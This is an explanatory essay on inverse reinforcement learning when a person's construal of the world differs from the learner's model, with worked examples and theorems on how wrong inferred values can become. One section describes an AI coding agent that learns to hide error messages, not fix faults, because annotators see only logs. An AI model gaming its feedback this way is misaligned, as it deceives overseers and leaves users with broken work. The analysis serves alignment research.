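The likelihood changes only inside Q, where the construed dynamics P_c replace the real ones. The learner finds the probability of a reward function by adding up the probabilities of all the (R, c) pairs that contain it. Standard IRL is the special case in which the prior P(R, c) assigns zero probability to every construal except the complete and correct one.

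This *joint inference* varies only the dynamics, so it covers people who are wrong about what an action leads to. It doesn't help a robot whose model lacks a feature the person cares about.

### Alice and the unlocked doors

Rane and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who is looking for coffee. A bakery sells delicious coffee and her favorite pastry, but it is in an enclosed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that Alice may not realize is unlocked. A fast-food place has decent coffee, but also a queue and high prices.

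Suppose a learner observes Alice once on each of three maps. On map 1 she can reach both places by the street. On maps 2 and 3 she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked door. When both places look reachable to her, she goes to her favorite with probability 0.95 and to the other with probability 0.05. (The Boltzmann formula gives these probabilities at β = 1 if the favorite is worth about 2.9 points more and walking carries no penalty.) When only one place looks reachable, she goes there.

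Alice goes to the bakery on map 1 and to the fast-food place on maps 2 and 3. Before observing anything, the joint learner assigns a probability of one quarter to each of four hypotheses about her.

| Alice prefers | Notices doors? | Map 1: bakery | Map 2: fast food | Map 3: fast food | Likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002375 | 0.2% |
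| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045125 | 4.3% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 90.7% |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.8% |

The standard learner assumes that Alice notices doors, so it uses only the top two rows. It compares 0.045125 with 0.002375 and puts the probability that she prefers fast food at 0.045125 / 0.0475, or 95 percent, because it counts two pieces of evidence for fast food and one for the bakery.

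The joint learner uses all four rows. Their likelihoods add up to 1.0475, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. In that column, the two rows where Alice prefers the bakery add up to about 91 percent. If she doesn't notice doors, she sees only one option on maps 2 and 3, so her visits there are no evidence about what she likes. Only map 1 gives such evidence, and there she went to the bakery.

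The two learners have the same data and the same rule for how preferences produce choices, and differ only in whether they allow that Alice might have missed the doors. Even if the joint learner had started out 95 percent sure that she notices doors, it would still have ended up leaning slightly toward the bakery, because the hypothesis that she prefers the bakery and misses the doors explains all three visits much better than any hypothesis in which she sees them.

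Rane and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulated grid worlds, and there is a theoretical limit on how much such a mistake can reduce reward. But we can already see from the arithmetic where the wrong answer comes from and ask what would correct it.

### More of the same data

Without map 1, the standard learner has only the two visits to the fast-food place. It compares likelihoods of 0.9025 (0.95 squared) for fast food and 0.0025 (0.05 squared) for the bakery, and gives fast food a probability of 99.7 percent. The joint learner also favors fast food, because that preference explains the visits whether or not Alice sees the doors, while a preference for the bakery explains them only if she doesn't. The likelihoods of its four hypotheses, in the order of the table, become 0.0025, 0.9025, 1 and 1, and the two in which she prefers the bakery have a combined probability of only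 about 35 percent.

If the learners keep observing Alice on maps like 2 and 3, where she always ends up with fast food, each visit multiplies the standard learner's odds in favor of fast food by 19. After ten visits it wrongly favors fast food by about six trillion to one. The joint learner's probability that she prefers the bakery rises to 38 percent after ten visits and 48 percent after fifty, approaching one half but never passing it. This probability rises because Alice has a small chance of making a stray choice, and without that chance it would stay at one third. A fast-food lover who could see the doors would occasionally have chosen the bakery, so as the visits accumulate without exception, it becomes more likely that Alice doesn't see them. But not seeing the doors doesn't indicate which place she prefers, so the learner approaches the even odds it started from.

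Fifty-fifty is the right answer here, since a person who sees only one option reveals no preference by taking it. Joint inference reflects this, while the standard learner treats the lack of options as evidence of a strong liking. When map 1 is included again, the joint learner's probability for the bakery rises toward 95 percent as visits of the other kind accumulate, because those visits settle the question of the doors and the choice on map 1 then shows the person's taste. Given the same visits, the standard learner becomes surer of fast food.

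The standard learner can sometimes infer Alice's preference correctly. If she can reach the bakery by the street on more than about 53 percent of the maps, her trips there eventually outweigh the others, and the learner concludes that she prefers the bakery. Its answer therefore depends on the town's layout. More data from the same mix of maps only makes the learner more confident in whichever answer that mix produces.

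Variety in the maps also helps ordinary IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behavior, reports a proof that if the dynamics of the training environments differ enough, a learned reward function will carry over to new environments even when the data don't fully identify it. In Alice's case, variety must also separate what she likes from what she notices. Map 1 serves the first purpose, and a single trip through an unlocked door would serve the second, since a person who doesn't know about the doors would never make that trip.

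A standard learner might also detect a problem with its model. If Alice notices doors, she should go to the bakery equally often on every kind of map. Instead, she goes 95 percent of the time when the street leads to it and never otherwise, which neither preference on the learner's list predicts. Bayes' rule alone won't reveal the poor fit, so the learner would need to check separately how well its best hypothesis matches her behavior.

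In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice on the road and therefore drives over it. They then fitted this behavior with an IRL program that assumed full attention. The program could add a reward for crossing ice between traffic cones and adjust how noisy and how short-sighted the driver was. Even the best combination produced a driver who mostly avoided a patch of ice that the original crossed about half the time, and who sometimes failed to reach the destination. The program had only a few kinds of reward to choose from, so some other reward function might still imitate the inattentive driver. But the result suggests that poor fit can sometimes reveal a wrong construal. In Alice's case, with only maps 2 and 3, there would be almost no misfit to notice, because a standard learner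 free to adjust its estimate of her consistency would fit her visits perfectly.

### Which construals to consider

Joint inference got Alice's values right because its hypotheses included "doesn't notice doors", with a reasonable prior probability. Value-guided construal in its pure form would rule out that hypothesis for a bakery-lover. If Alice likes the bakery and a door is the only way in, keeping the door in mind gets her something worth 2.9 points for one point of effort, so she ought to notice it. The theory also rules out a fast-food lover who notices the door, since she has no use for it. That leaves the top and bottom rows of the table, so a learner that followed the theory strictly would conclude with a probability of about 95 percent that Alice prefers fast food, and would be as wrong about her values as the standard learner, even though it took her construal into account.

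The example depends on people simplifying badly, or at least being slow to change how they simplify. There is evidence that people do this. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) argued in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* that people avoid the effort of switching to a new representation as well as the effort of holding a detailed one. In two online studies with 377 and 294 adults, a model that included both kinds of effort explained people's good choices, bad choices and reaction times. Rane and colleagues based their grid worlds on the mazes from this work. Some squares in a solid-looking block are a lighter blue, and a player who notices the difference can walk through them.

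Banerjee and colleagues deal with imperfect attention differently. They add a term to the value of each construal that makes a person more or less likely to attend to a certain kind of object, whether or not it is useful to do so. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota will look out for ice by default, and someone from southern California may not. They then reverse the usual problem by assuming the reward is known and inferring the biases. With 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well. It had more trouble with a bias to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that it tends to outweigh the bias. The researchers specified the possible biases in advance, and they leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

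Alice could also have a mistaken belief that the learner doesn't consider. Suppose she likes the bakery and knows about the doors, but wrongly believes that the bakery is closed on Sundays. The joint learner observes her on three Sundays, once on each map, and she has fast food every time. Because it considers only whether she notices doors, it assigns a 97 percent probability to the wrong preference. Adding "thinks the bakery is closed" as a third construal, with the same prior probability as the other two, lowers this to 73 percent. The learner still favors the wrong preference but is no longer confident, and observing her on a few weekdays would correct the error. Joint inference therefore needs to include the person's actual construal among those it considers, and to observe situations in which that construal and the alternatives lead to different behavior.

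Making the list of construals long enough is hard. Seven things a person might or might not have in mind give 128 construals, and thirty give more than a billion, not counting false beliefs about things like opening hours. Rane and colleagues wrote their list by hand, knowing which features of the grid people might miss, and they say this approach would clearly be insufficient in the real world.

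A longer list of rewards can also cause trouble. Suppose Alice prefers the bakery and knows the doors are unlocked, but hates walking through other people's buildings. She will go to the bakery on map 1 and have fast food on maps 2 and 3, just as she would if she had never noticed the doors. Once the learner allows for that dislike, it can't tell from any number of further walks whether she is avoiding the doors or hasn't noticed them. She would be grateful to hear about the doors only in the second case. The learner can find out by telling her about them and seeing where she goes next.

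## Theorems on how wrong the inferred values can be

The learner that overlooked Alice's missed doors drew one wrong conclusion about her taste in coffee. How much that matters depends on how large such errors can get in general. Some theorems limit the harm that a given difference between two models of the world can cause, and others imply that there is no limit. These results are compatible because the limits apply to a learner that copies a person's behavior in the environment where it observed them, while the other theorems concern the reward function it infers and may use elsewhere.

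### How far apart are two reward functions?

Skalse and Abate point out that subtracting one reward function from another is a very poor way to compare them. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal without changing which policies are best. Multiplying every reward by a tiny positive number, or by the negative of that number, gives two reward functions that are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders.

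Their replacement first removes the differences that never affect how policies rank, then rescales both reward functions to the same length and takes half the straight-line distance between them, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Nora chooses between the train, the bus and walking every evening, and her true rewards for them are 2, 1 and 0. A learner that infers 20, 10 and 0 is at distance 0, since it would always choose as she would. One that infers 1, 2 and 0 is at 0.5, and one that infers 0, 1 and 2 is at 1.

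This distance matters because it tracks *regret*, the true reward a person loses by switching to a policy that the learned function rates at least as highly as their current one. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Both constants depend on the environment.

They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second, *potential shaping*, subtracts an amount when the person leaves each state and adds another when they arrive at the next, with the amounts chosen so that over a whole journey they cancel except for a sum fixed by the starting state. The third, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible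 next states (S′) that an action can lead to, while keeping the action's average reward the same. That average depends on how likely each next state is, which is part of the dynamics, so a redistribution that preserves the ranking of policies under one person's beliefs about the dynamics may change it under another's.

### A ceiling on lost reward

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that watches an expert whose environment has different dynamics from its own. They had in mind a self-driving car that learns from people driving another model of car. The two environments have the same states, actions and true reward function.

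Their learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL. It looks for the most random policy that spends as much time in each state as the expert did, and the reward function is whatever would make that policy a sensible one. Call the policy it learns from an expert in its own world π₁, and the policy it learns from the expert in the other world π₂. The theorem says that

|V(π₁) − V(π₂)| ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · d

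V(π) is the average total discounted reward that policy π earns in the learner's world under the true reward function. |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty attached to any state. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the two worlds' probabilities are summed over all possible next states, and d is the largest of these sums. It is 0 if the two worlds' probabilities are identical and 2 if some action in some state leads to entirely different next states in each. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because rewards accumulate over time, and the second because an error in the dynamics can recur at every step.

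The proof uses the fact that total reward depends only on how much time a policy spends in each state, so a learner that matches the expert's time in each state earns the same reward as the expert. Therefore π₁ earns what the best behavior earns in the learner's world, and π₂ earns what the best behavior earns in the expert's world. An existing theorem bounds the difference between these two rewards. The argument assumes that the learner can match the expert's time in each state. Sometimes it can't, and Viano and colleagues give a test for whether it can.

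If γ is 0.9 and |R|max is 1, the bound is 90 times d. Suppose one of the worlds has a door where the other has a wall. Stepping forward takes you through the door in the first world and leaves you in place in the second. The two outcome distributions don't overlap, so d is 2 and the bound is 180. But with rewards between −1 and 1, every policy's total discounted reward is between −10 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Two policies can never differ by more than 20, so a bound of 180 gives no information.

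The bound is informative only when d is below about 0.22, meaning that the probabilities of any action's results differ between the two worlds by less than 11 percentage points. When γ is 0.99, the difference must be below about 1 percentage point. Because d measures only the largest disagreement, a map that misses one door gives the same bound as a map that is wrong about every street.

Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, which normally means that no smaller formula would hold in every case. Their evidence is an example with a good place worth 1 per step, a bad place worth −1, and an action that always leads to the good place in the learner's world but sometimes fails in the expert's. The gap in this example is γ/(1 − γ) times d. When γ is 0.9 and d is 2, the gap is 18, a tenth of the bound. The example therefore shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not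 that it can reach the bound.

A slightly different example nearly reaches the bound. Someone stands on a ledge above a pond, gaining 1 for every moment on the ledge and losing 1 for every moment in the water, which they can't get out of. The expert's ledge is wet, with a 1 percent chance of slipping off at each moment. The learner's ledge is dry, so to spend as much time in the water as the expert did, the learner has to jump in with the same probability. It earns about 8.35 instead of the 10 it could have earned, a loss of 1.65 against a bound of 1.8. So calling the bound "tight" is fair when small errors recur at every step, but misleading when the error is a single missed door.

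The same paper proposes training the learner against an imaginary opponent, which takes control with some probability at each step and makes the worst available move. This teaches the learner to be cautious. In the paper's example, the loss disappears if the opponent's share of the moves is set to d/2. In simulated grid worlds, ordinary IRL got worse as the expert's dynamics moved away from the learner's, while the cautious version stayed close to the ideal, though it sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's moves had little noise. For a missed door, however, d/2 is 1, and the opponent would make every move, so the method suits people who have the odds slightly wrong but can't help with people who lack a concept.

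### Planning with one map and walking through another

Rane and colleagues apply this theorem to construals by replacing the two worlds with the real dynamics and the person's construed dynamics. The left-hand side then compares a learner that allows for the construal with one that doesn't. Rane and colleagues repeat that the bound is tight, and conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly with the discount factor, the largest reward and the mismatch.

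The expert in the theorem plans and acts in the same world, but Alice plans with a map that lacks some doors and then walks through the real streets, where her plan may be far from the best one. The proof as written does not cover her case, because the learner observes her plan carried out in the real town, not the best behavior in some other town.

We can repair it in two steps, assuming that the learner that allows for the construal ends up with the best policy. The first step compares the best possible return in the real town with the return Alice expects from her plan on her own map. The second compares the return she expects with the return the plan actually delivers. The difference in each step is at most the original bound, in the second because a single policy earns similar returns under similar dynamics. The bound therefore doubles, to 360 for the missed door, although returns can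 still differ by at most 20. The doubled bound is informative only when Alice has the odds wrong by less than about 6 percentage points, and a missing door always makes her error larger than that.

The exact gap is easier to understand than the bound. It is what Alice herself loses by planning with her own map. A learner that copies her movements eats fast food when she does, and does as well as she did. If people choose their simplifications as the theory of value-guided construal says, this loss is small by design, at most one point of reward for each thing they leave out. (Alice, as the bakery example had to assume, is less careful than that.)

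The theorem limits how much a learner loses by imitating someone in the setting where it observed them, and the person's own good sense keeps that loss down. This seems to me the main weakness in using the theorem as an argument for modeling construals, because the serious harm comes later, when the learner applies what it inferred in a new setting. For example, a helper that concludes Alice loves fast food will bring it every morning to her office, where no doors are in the way.

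Viano and colleagues do have a theorem about carrying a reward function to a new world. In the most favorable case, the learner infers the reward using the expert's exact dynamics, then plans in its own world. The bound now contains the square root of d and a third factor of 1/(1 − γ). With four actions, γ at 0.9 and all true and learned rewards between −1 and 1, worlds that differ by only 0.02 give a bound of over 400, against the same possible range of 20. So this theorem gives no useful guarantee even when the learner knows exactly how the person sees the situation. There is a deeper reason for this than a loose bound.

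### Preferences that leave no trace in behavior

Suppose Nora's bus ends at either the park or the canal, depending on the driver, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She gains k points if it ends at the park and loses k if it ends at the canal. Her expected gain from the destination is therefore zero, so her choices are the same whether k is 0, 100 or −100.

The real odds are 60 to 40. At those odds, the destination adds 0.6k − 0.4k, or 0.2k.

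| k | What the destination adds at 50:50 | What it adds at 60:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −100 | 0 | −20 |

Someone who wants to help Nora and knows the real odds should push her toward the bus in the first case and away from it in the last. But all three Noras always behave identically, so whatever a learner infers from their behavior will be wrong about at least two of them. Since k can be any number, the error has no limit.

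Moving reward between the park and the canal in this way is an S′-redistribution under Nora's beliefs. Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution under some dynamics if, under those dynamics, every action in every state has the same average reward in both. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational person's policy determines their reward function only up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. This ambiguity is harmless if the learner is right about the dynamics and uses the reward under those same dynamics, because neither change affects how policies rank there. With perfect behavioral data, the learner can then rank policies correctly.

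The guarantee fails if the dynamics differ at all. Whenever two sets of odds for the same action differ, some set of rewards averages to zero under one but not the other. At real odds of 51 to 49, Nora's destination adds 0.02k, so k only has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. Skalse and Abate report that even a mild error in the dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

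The same thing can happen in reverse. Suppose Nora knows that the odds are 60 to 40 and doesn't care where the bus stops, while the learner assumes even odds. With even odds, k = 0 and k = 100 predict the same behavior, so the learner could settle on 100. If it then acts in the real world, it overvalues the bus by 20 points.

Doors are an extreme case. Alice believes that no one can walk through the building, so her map gives passing through it a probability of zero, and any reward she attaches to doing so adds nothing to the average reward of any route. Her route would be the same whether she loved or hated walking through other people's buildings. Joint inference can establish that she hasn't noticed the doors, but even a learner that knows this for certain can't learn from her walks how she would feel about using them.

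A wrong discount factor causes similar errors. Someone who discounts at 0.9 is indifferent to losing k points now and gaining k/0.9 at the next step, so their behavior doesn't show whether their rewards include this trade. At a discount factor of 0.95, the trade is worth about 0.056k. Skalse and Abate list a slightly wrong discount factor, along with slightly wrong dynamics, as a source of very large errors.

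I think this is less alarming than it first looks, for two reasons. First, a behavioral model counts as robust in this framework only if it gives an acceptable answer for *every* possible reward function. One peculiar reward function is enough to fail it, and a Nora who would give 100 points to end up at the park may not exist. Second, a learner that starts with sensible expectations about what people care about will usually do much better than the worst case. The theorem can't be used to calculate how much better, because it contains no probabilities over people.

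The second reason is that the fully general result needs rewards that depend on where an action leads. Many researchers define rewards on states and actions only. Skalse and Abate don't, because averaging over the next state gives a reward function that is equivalent only under the original dynamics. The most restrictive option is to attach rewards only to places, as the theorem about experts in other worlds does. Then the park has the same value to Nora however she gets there, and an evening on which she could walk to either the park or the canal would reveal k. But if the bus is her only way of reaching either, restricting the rewards doesn't help. Telling Nora the real odds and seeing whether she changes her mind does help, as with Alice and the doors.

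### Why a wrong noise level does less harm

By contrast, a mistake about β, which measures how carefully Nora chooses, rescales her inferred rewards, because β and the reward always appear multiplied together in the Boltzmann formula. If Nora's real β is 2 and she thinks the train is one point better than the bus, a learner that assumes a β of 1 will infer that she thinks it is two points better, since 1 × 2 predicts the same choices as 2 × 1. In general, the learner recovers her true rewards multiplied by the real β and divided by the assumed one, apart from the harmless ambiguity described above.

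Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one of the three changes that do not affect the ranking of policies. Getting Nora's noise level, β, wrong only rescales the inferred rewards in this way, so the learner still ranks policies as she would, even if β is off by a factor of a thousand. By contrast, any error in the dynamics, however small, can make the inferred ranking wrong.

That contrast holds only if the learner's model of the dynamics is right and Nora is equally careful in every situation. The size of the reward also matters when someone weighs it against something else. A learner that thinks Nora is more careless than she is will infer stronger feelings than she has, so it will favor her too often when it must choose between her convenience and another passenger's. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved impossibility results for broader ignorance about how a person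 plans.

### Options the person never considered

A wrong list of options does more harm than a wrong β, and it is possible to say exactly how much. Suppose a robot compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and its list contains everything the person considered plus some options they never noticed. Working through the Boltzmann formula gives

odds the robot infers = correct odds × P(considered | R₁) / P(considered | R₂)

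Here P(considered | R) is the probability that someone with reward function R, choosing from the robot's longer list, would pick an option the person actually considered. The factor applies once for each choice the robot observes.

A guest reads only the front page of a menu, which offers soup and salad, and misses the risotto on the back. The robot has read both pages and thinks that someone who loves rich food would order the risotto 80 percent of the time, and someone who prefers light food 10 percent of the time. The factor is then 0.2/0.9, so each meal makes the odds of "loves rich food" 4.5 times lower than they should be, whichever front-page dish the guest orders. After five meals the error is about 1,800 to one. To correct it, the choice between soup and salad would have to favor the right answer by more than 4.5 to 1 at each meal, but that choice is rarely such strong evidence.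 The factor of 19 that misled the standard learner about Alice has the same source.

The formula may also explain why Freedman and colleagues found that errors about the available options are usually harmless but occasionally very harmful. If the overlooked options would be about equally tempting under both reward functions, the factor is close to 1 and the error has little effect. The error does harm when the overlooked option would have distinguished the two functions.

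If the robot's list omits an option that the person considered and rejected, the factor is inverted. The robot then misses the evidence from that rejection and gives too much weight to any reward function under which the rejected option looked good.

### Missing features and wrong weights

The errors so far concern what a person believes. The learner may also lack a feature that the person cares about. The best-known theorem on this is in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). As Skalse and Abate summarize it, under certain assumptions, if a learned reward function depends on only some of the features that the true reward function depends on, then optimizing the learned function can lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad according to the true one.

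For example, suppose a robot in an old woman's house has ten hours a day to divide between cleaning and keeping her company. The value to her is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each, so the first hour of either matters far more than the fifth. Five hours of each is best and gives a value of 3.2. If the reward function contains only cleaning, the robot will keep taking time from company, because more cleaning always increases its reward a little. When one minute of company is left, the value to her is −1.8. At one second it is −5.9, and it falls without limit as the time approaches zero.

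This depends heavily on how much she values each additional hour. If every hour of either were worth one point, regardless of how many she already had, any division of the ten hours would give her ten points and the missing feature would do her no harm. The harm comes from combining a shared resource with a feature whose loss hurts more as less of it remains. Both are common in human life, but neither is universal, so anyone applying the theorem to a particular robot has to check for them.

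Neth (2026) objects that the model considers only learned functions that leave something out, when a learned function might include every feature and still be simpler than the real one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. The agent in the paper cares about all the features people care about and, like people, prefers more of each. It differs from people only in how much of one feature it will give up for another.

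Another theorem concerns an agent that becomes ever better at optimizing. It depends on the frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can improve one feature without worsening another. An agent of this kind that will bring human value down to η or below exists if and only if people value some outcome on the frontier at η or less. In a restaurant example, where the agent cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, one such agent makes as many meals as it can and lets satisfaction fall to nothing.

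The robot can go wrong in the same way if it values company as well as cleaning but gives company a thousandth of the weight. It will spend 36 seconds a day talking to the old woman, and her value will be about −2.3, so she gains almost nothing from the robot sharing her list of features. This limits what concept agreement can achieve in value learning, because a learner with exactly the right concepts still needs evidence about how the person trades them off against one another.

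Cross and colleagues also consider agents that agree with people about the value of nearly every outcome. In a railway example with four possible outcomes, the agent values three as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They prove that in a world that varies continuously, for any nonzero rate of disagreement the designers tolerate, some reward function stays within that rate and still leads to the worst outcome. They construct this function by adding a thin spike of reward at the state people like least. An agreement test that samples typical situations will almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimizer will go straight to it.

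The paper says that such a function is not particularly natural, and that the proof shows only that catastrophic functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. I agree, and would add that the theorem concerns the limit of unlimited optimization. It is a good reason to distrust a high average score on an agreement test when the system will optimize hard, but it doesn't estimate the danger.

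### Judging what one cannot see

Most of these results are about demonstrations, but the same algebra applies to the comparisons used to train language models. For example, an annotator might compare two runs of an AI agent that was supposed to fix a program, seeing only the log of each run. A log may show an error, or it may be clean, either because the agent fixed the fault or because it left the fault in place and hid the error message.

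Suppose a real fix is worth 10 to her and any failure is worth 0. From experience, she believes that nine in ten clean logs mean a real fix, so she scores a clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and a visible error at 0. If a reward model's designers assume that she sees everything, the model will learn that a real fix and a hidden failure are each worth 9, because her choices can never distinguish them.

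If an honest attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise leaves a visible error, it scores 6.3 on average. Hiding the error message always scores 9, so an agent trained on these scores will learn to hide errors. Yet by the annotator's own values, an honest attempt is worth 7 on average and a hidden failure is worth nothing. The annotator judges sensibly from what she can see, and the only wrong assumption is the one about her access to the facts.

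The designers could drop that assumption and model her beliefs instead. Write F for the value of a real fix and H for the value of a hidden failure. A clean log's score then tells them that

0.9 F + 0.1 H = 9

The correct answer, F = 10 and H = 0, fits, but so do F = 9 and H = 9, and F = 8 and H = 18, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. The last pair makes hiding the fault better than fixing it. As with Nora's bus, any difference in values that averages to zero under the person's beliefs doesn't affect her choices, so even a learner that knows those beliefs exactly can't infer it from her choices.

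More kinds of evidence give more equations. If the annotator sometimes also receives a test report that leaves her in no doubt that the fix is real, she scores those runs at 10. This gives F = 10, and the first equation then gives H = 0. In general, each thing she might see gives a row of the probabilities she assigns to the possible outcomes after seeing it. If there are as many linearly independent rows as possible outcomes, her scores determine the value of every outcome. Otherwise, some values stay undetermined however many comparisons she makes.

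Checking this condition for a real reward model would require a list of the possible outcomes and the annotator's probabilities for them, and nobody has either. Designers can still improve the feedback by having annotators examine a sample of runs more closely, so that they recognize hidden failures and score them accordingly.

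## Concept mismatch and mistaken assumptions about rationality as separate errors

The annotator who scored a hidden failure as highly as a real fix reasoned well from what she could see. A colleague with the full test report might give the same wrong score because she was tired, or because she always favors the shorter log. Showing the full report would help the first annotator but not her colleague, who already had it.

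Behavior depends on what a person wants, what she takes the situation to be, and how she gets from there to an action:

behavior = planner( construal, reward function )

The *planner* is the procedure that turns a construal and a reward function into a policy. The error is concept mismatch if a learner is wrong about the construal, and rationality misspecification if it is wrong about the planner. A chess player who never learned the *en passant* rule can correctly calculate six moves ahead and still lose a pawn to a capture she didn't know was legal. Another player may know every rule but simply take the nearest piece.

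### Five explanations of one walk

Suppose a learner sees Alice walk past an unlocked building with the bakery's courtyard behind it and buy her coffee at the fast-food place. At least five explanations fit this behavior. The table gives her most probable choice under each explanation after each of three changes.

| Why Alice bought fast food | Someone tells her the door is unlocked | The bakery moves to the street | The same morning repeats |
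|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers it | Fast food | Fast food | Fast food |
| She doesn't distinguish locked doors from unlocked ones | Bakery, once she grasps the distinction; she may then try other doors | Bakery | Fast food |
| She wrongly believes this door is locked | Bakery, with no change at other doors | Bakery | Fast food |
| Habit | Fast food, at least for a while | Fast food, at least for a while | Fast food |
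| Random error: she prefers the bakery and knows about the door | Bakery | Bakery | Bakery |

Repeating the morning exposes only random error, which is also the only explanation in the table, apart from preference, that the Boltzmann formula allows for. Moving the bakery to the street is a better test because the door no longer matters.

Habit is hard to tell from preference, because an Alice who goes to the fast-food place only out of habit gives the same answers as an Alice who loves it. To tell them apart, the learner would have to watch her in a town where she has no routine, or wait for the routine to fade. Habit is a fault in the planner. This Alice knows about the door and prefers the bakery, but neither fact affects where she goes. She would still be glad if a helper brought her a pastry, unlike an Alice who loves fast food.

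### A missing concept and a false belief

The three changes don't cleanly separate an Alice who lacks the distinction between locked and unlocked doors from one who is wrong about a single door. The difference appears in how she behaves at other doors. A false belief is a wrong answer to a question the person can ask, such as whether this door is locked. Someone who lacks the concept never asks the question, so she goes wrong everywhere it arises.

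Suppose Alice passes three unlocked doors, each of which would have led her to the bakery. If one person in ten is wrong about any given door, and the mistakes are independent, one person in a thousand is wrong about all three. If one person in fifty doesn't distinguish locked doors from unlocked ones, a missing concept is twenty times as likely as three separate false beliefs. A learner that models only beliefs about particular doors will assign her behavior a very low probability if she likes the bakery, and so may conclude that she dislikes it.

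A critic could say that the standard example of concept mismatch is an example of false belief instead. Rane and colleagues write that Alice could cut through some buildings "if only she knew that they are unlocked". She evidently has the concept of an unlocked door but lacks a fact about these buildings. Most of their everyday examples are similar, such as a teenager who doesn't realize that vaping is harmful, or a driver who knows what a car is but starts to merge because she hasn't seen the one in her blind spot. Their simulated demonstrators are better examples of concept mismatch, because they ignore the difference between light and dark squares.

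The criticism of the story is fair, and it weakens any claim to novelty, since in 2018 Reddy and colleagues had already inferred people's false beliefs about dynamics from their behavior. But it doesn't weaken the formal result, because in the equations a missing concept and a false belief both replace the real dynamics with different ones, and a learner that ignores this makes the same kind of error in both cases.

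The difference also matters when correcting the person. If Alice mistakenly thinks the door is locked, one sentence is enough to correct her, but the child who grabs the taller glass of juice may not be convinced by hearing that both glasses hold the same amount.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a learner with no assumptions about the planner cannot infer an agent's values by choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior, however long it watches. Here, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy.

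1. Give the learner everything behavior could ever reveal. It knows the environment and the person's policy π exactly, so further observation adds nothing.

2. The learner must now split π into a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π. Every reward function passes this test. For any R, there is a planner that ignores what it receives and always returns π.

3. The learner therefore needs some other reason to favor one pair over another. Armstrong and Mindermann try simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

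4. No pair can be much simpler than π itself, because one short instruction, "run p on R", recovers π from the pair.

5. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than π. In one, the person wants nothing and does π anyway. In another, she gets a point for each thing she in fact does, and greedily collects the points. In a third, she loses a point for each thing she does, and always picks whatever is worst for her. A short program can build each of these from π, so they are among the simplest pairs available.

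6. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a twin, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite and is exactly as bad at getting it. Adding two minus signs costs almost nothing, so simplicity can't separate the twins.

Under the absurd pairs, Alice either has no desires and happens to walk to the fast-food place, wants only to walk that exact route, or hates every step of it and always chooses what she hates.

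Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. The sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Part of their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so the split between planner and reward must contain information that the behavior does not.

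The proof has one weakness, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as negation and picking the largest number, have short programs. That seems reasonable, since designing a language that favors the right pair would require already knowing which pair is right.

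### Does the argument extend to construals?

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner includes everything between reward and behavior, and they say it must capture human limitations such as false beliefs. In that sense, their result already covers people with strange construals. It is less obvious what happens if the learner knows that the person plans flawlessly but doesn't know her construal.

The ambiguity remains if any picture of the world can count as a construal. For any reward function that values one place above another, the person might believe that each action she takes leads to the better place and that any alternative would lead to the worse one. Her behavior is then optimal in the world as she sees it. Alice could want only to see the sea and still walk to the fast-food place, if she believed that each turn on her route led to the beach and every other turn led to a swamp. The same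 walk would fit a preference for the swamp if she believed the reverse about where the turns led. A short program can build these beliefs from her policy, so simplicity doesn't rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which beliefs and desires vary together in this way. A player holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She plans sensibly in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites.

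They suggest that someone could tell these players apart by examining the algorithm each one runs. One estimates her chances from the cards, and the other from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. A human player's variables are in her brain, so someone would first have to match them to concepts.

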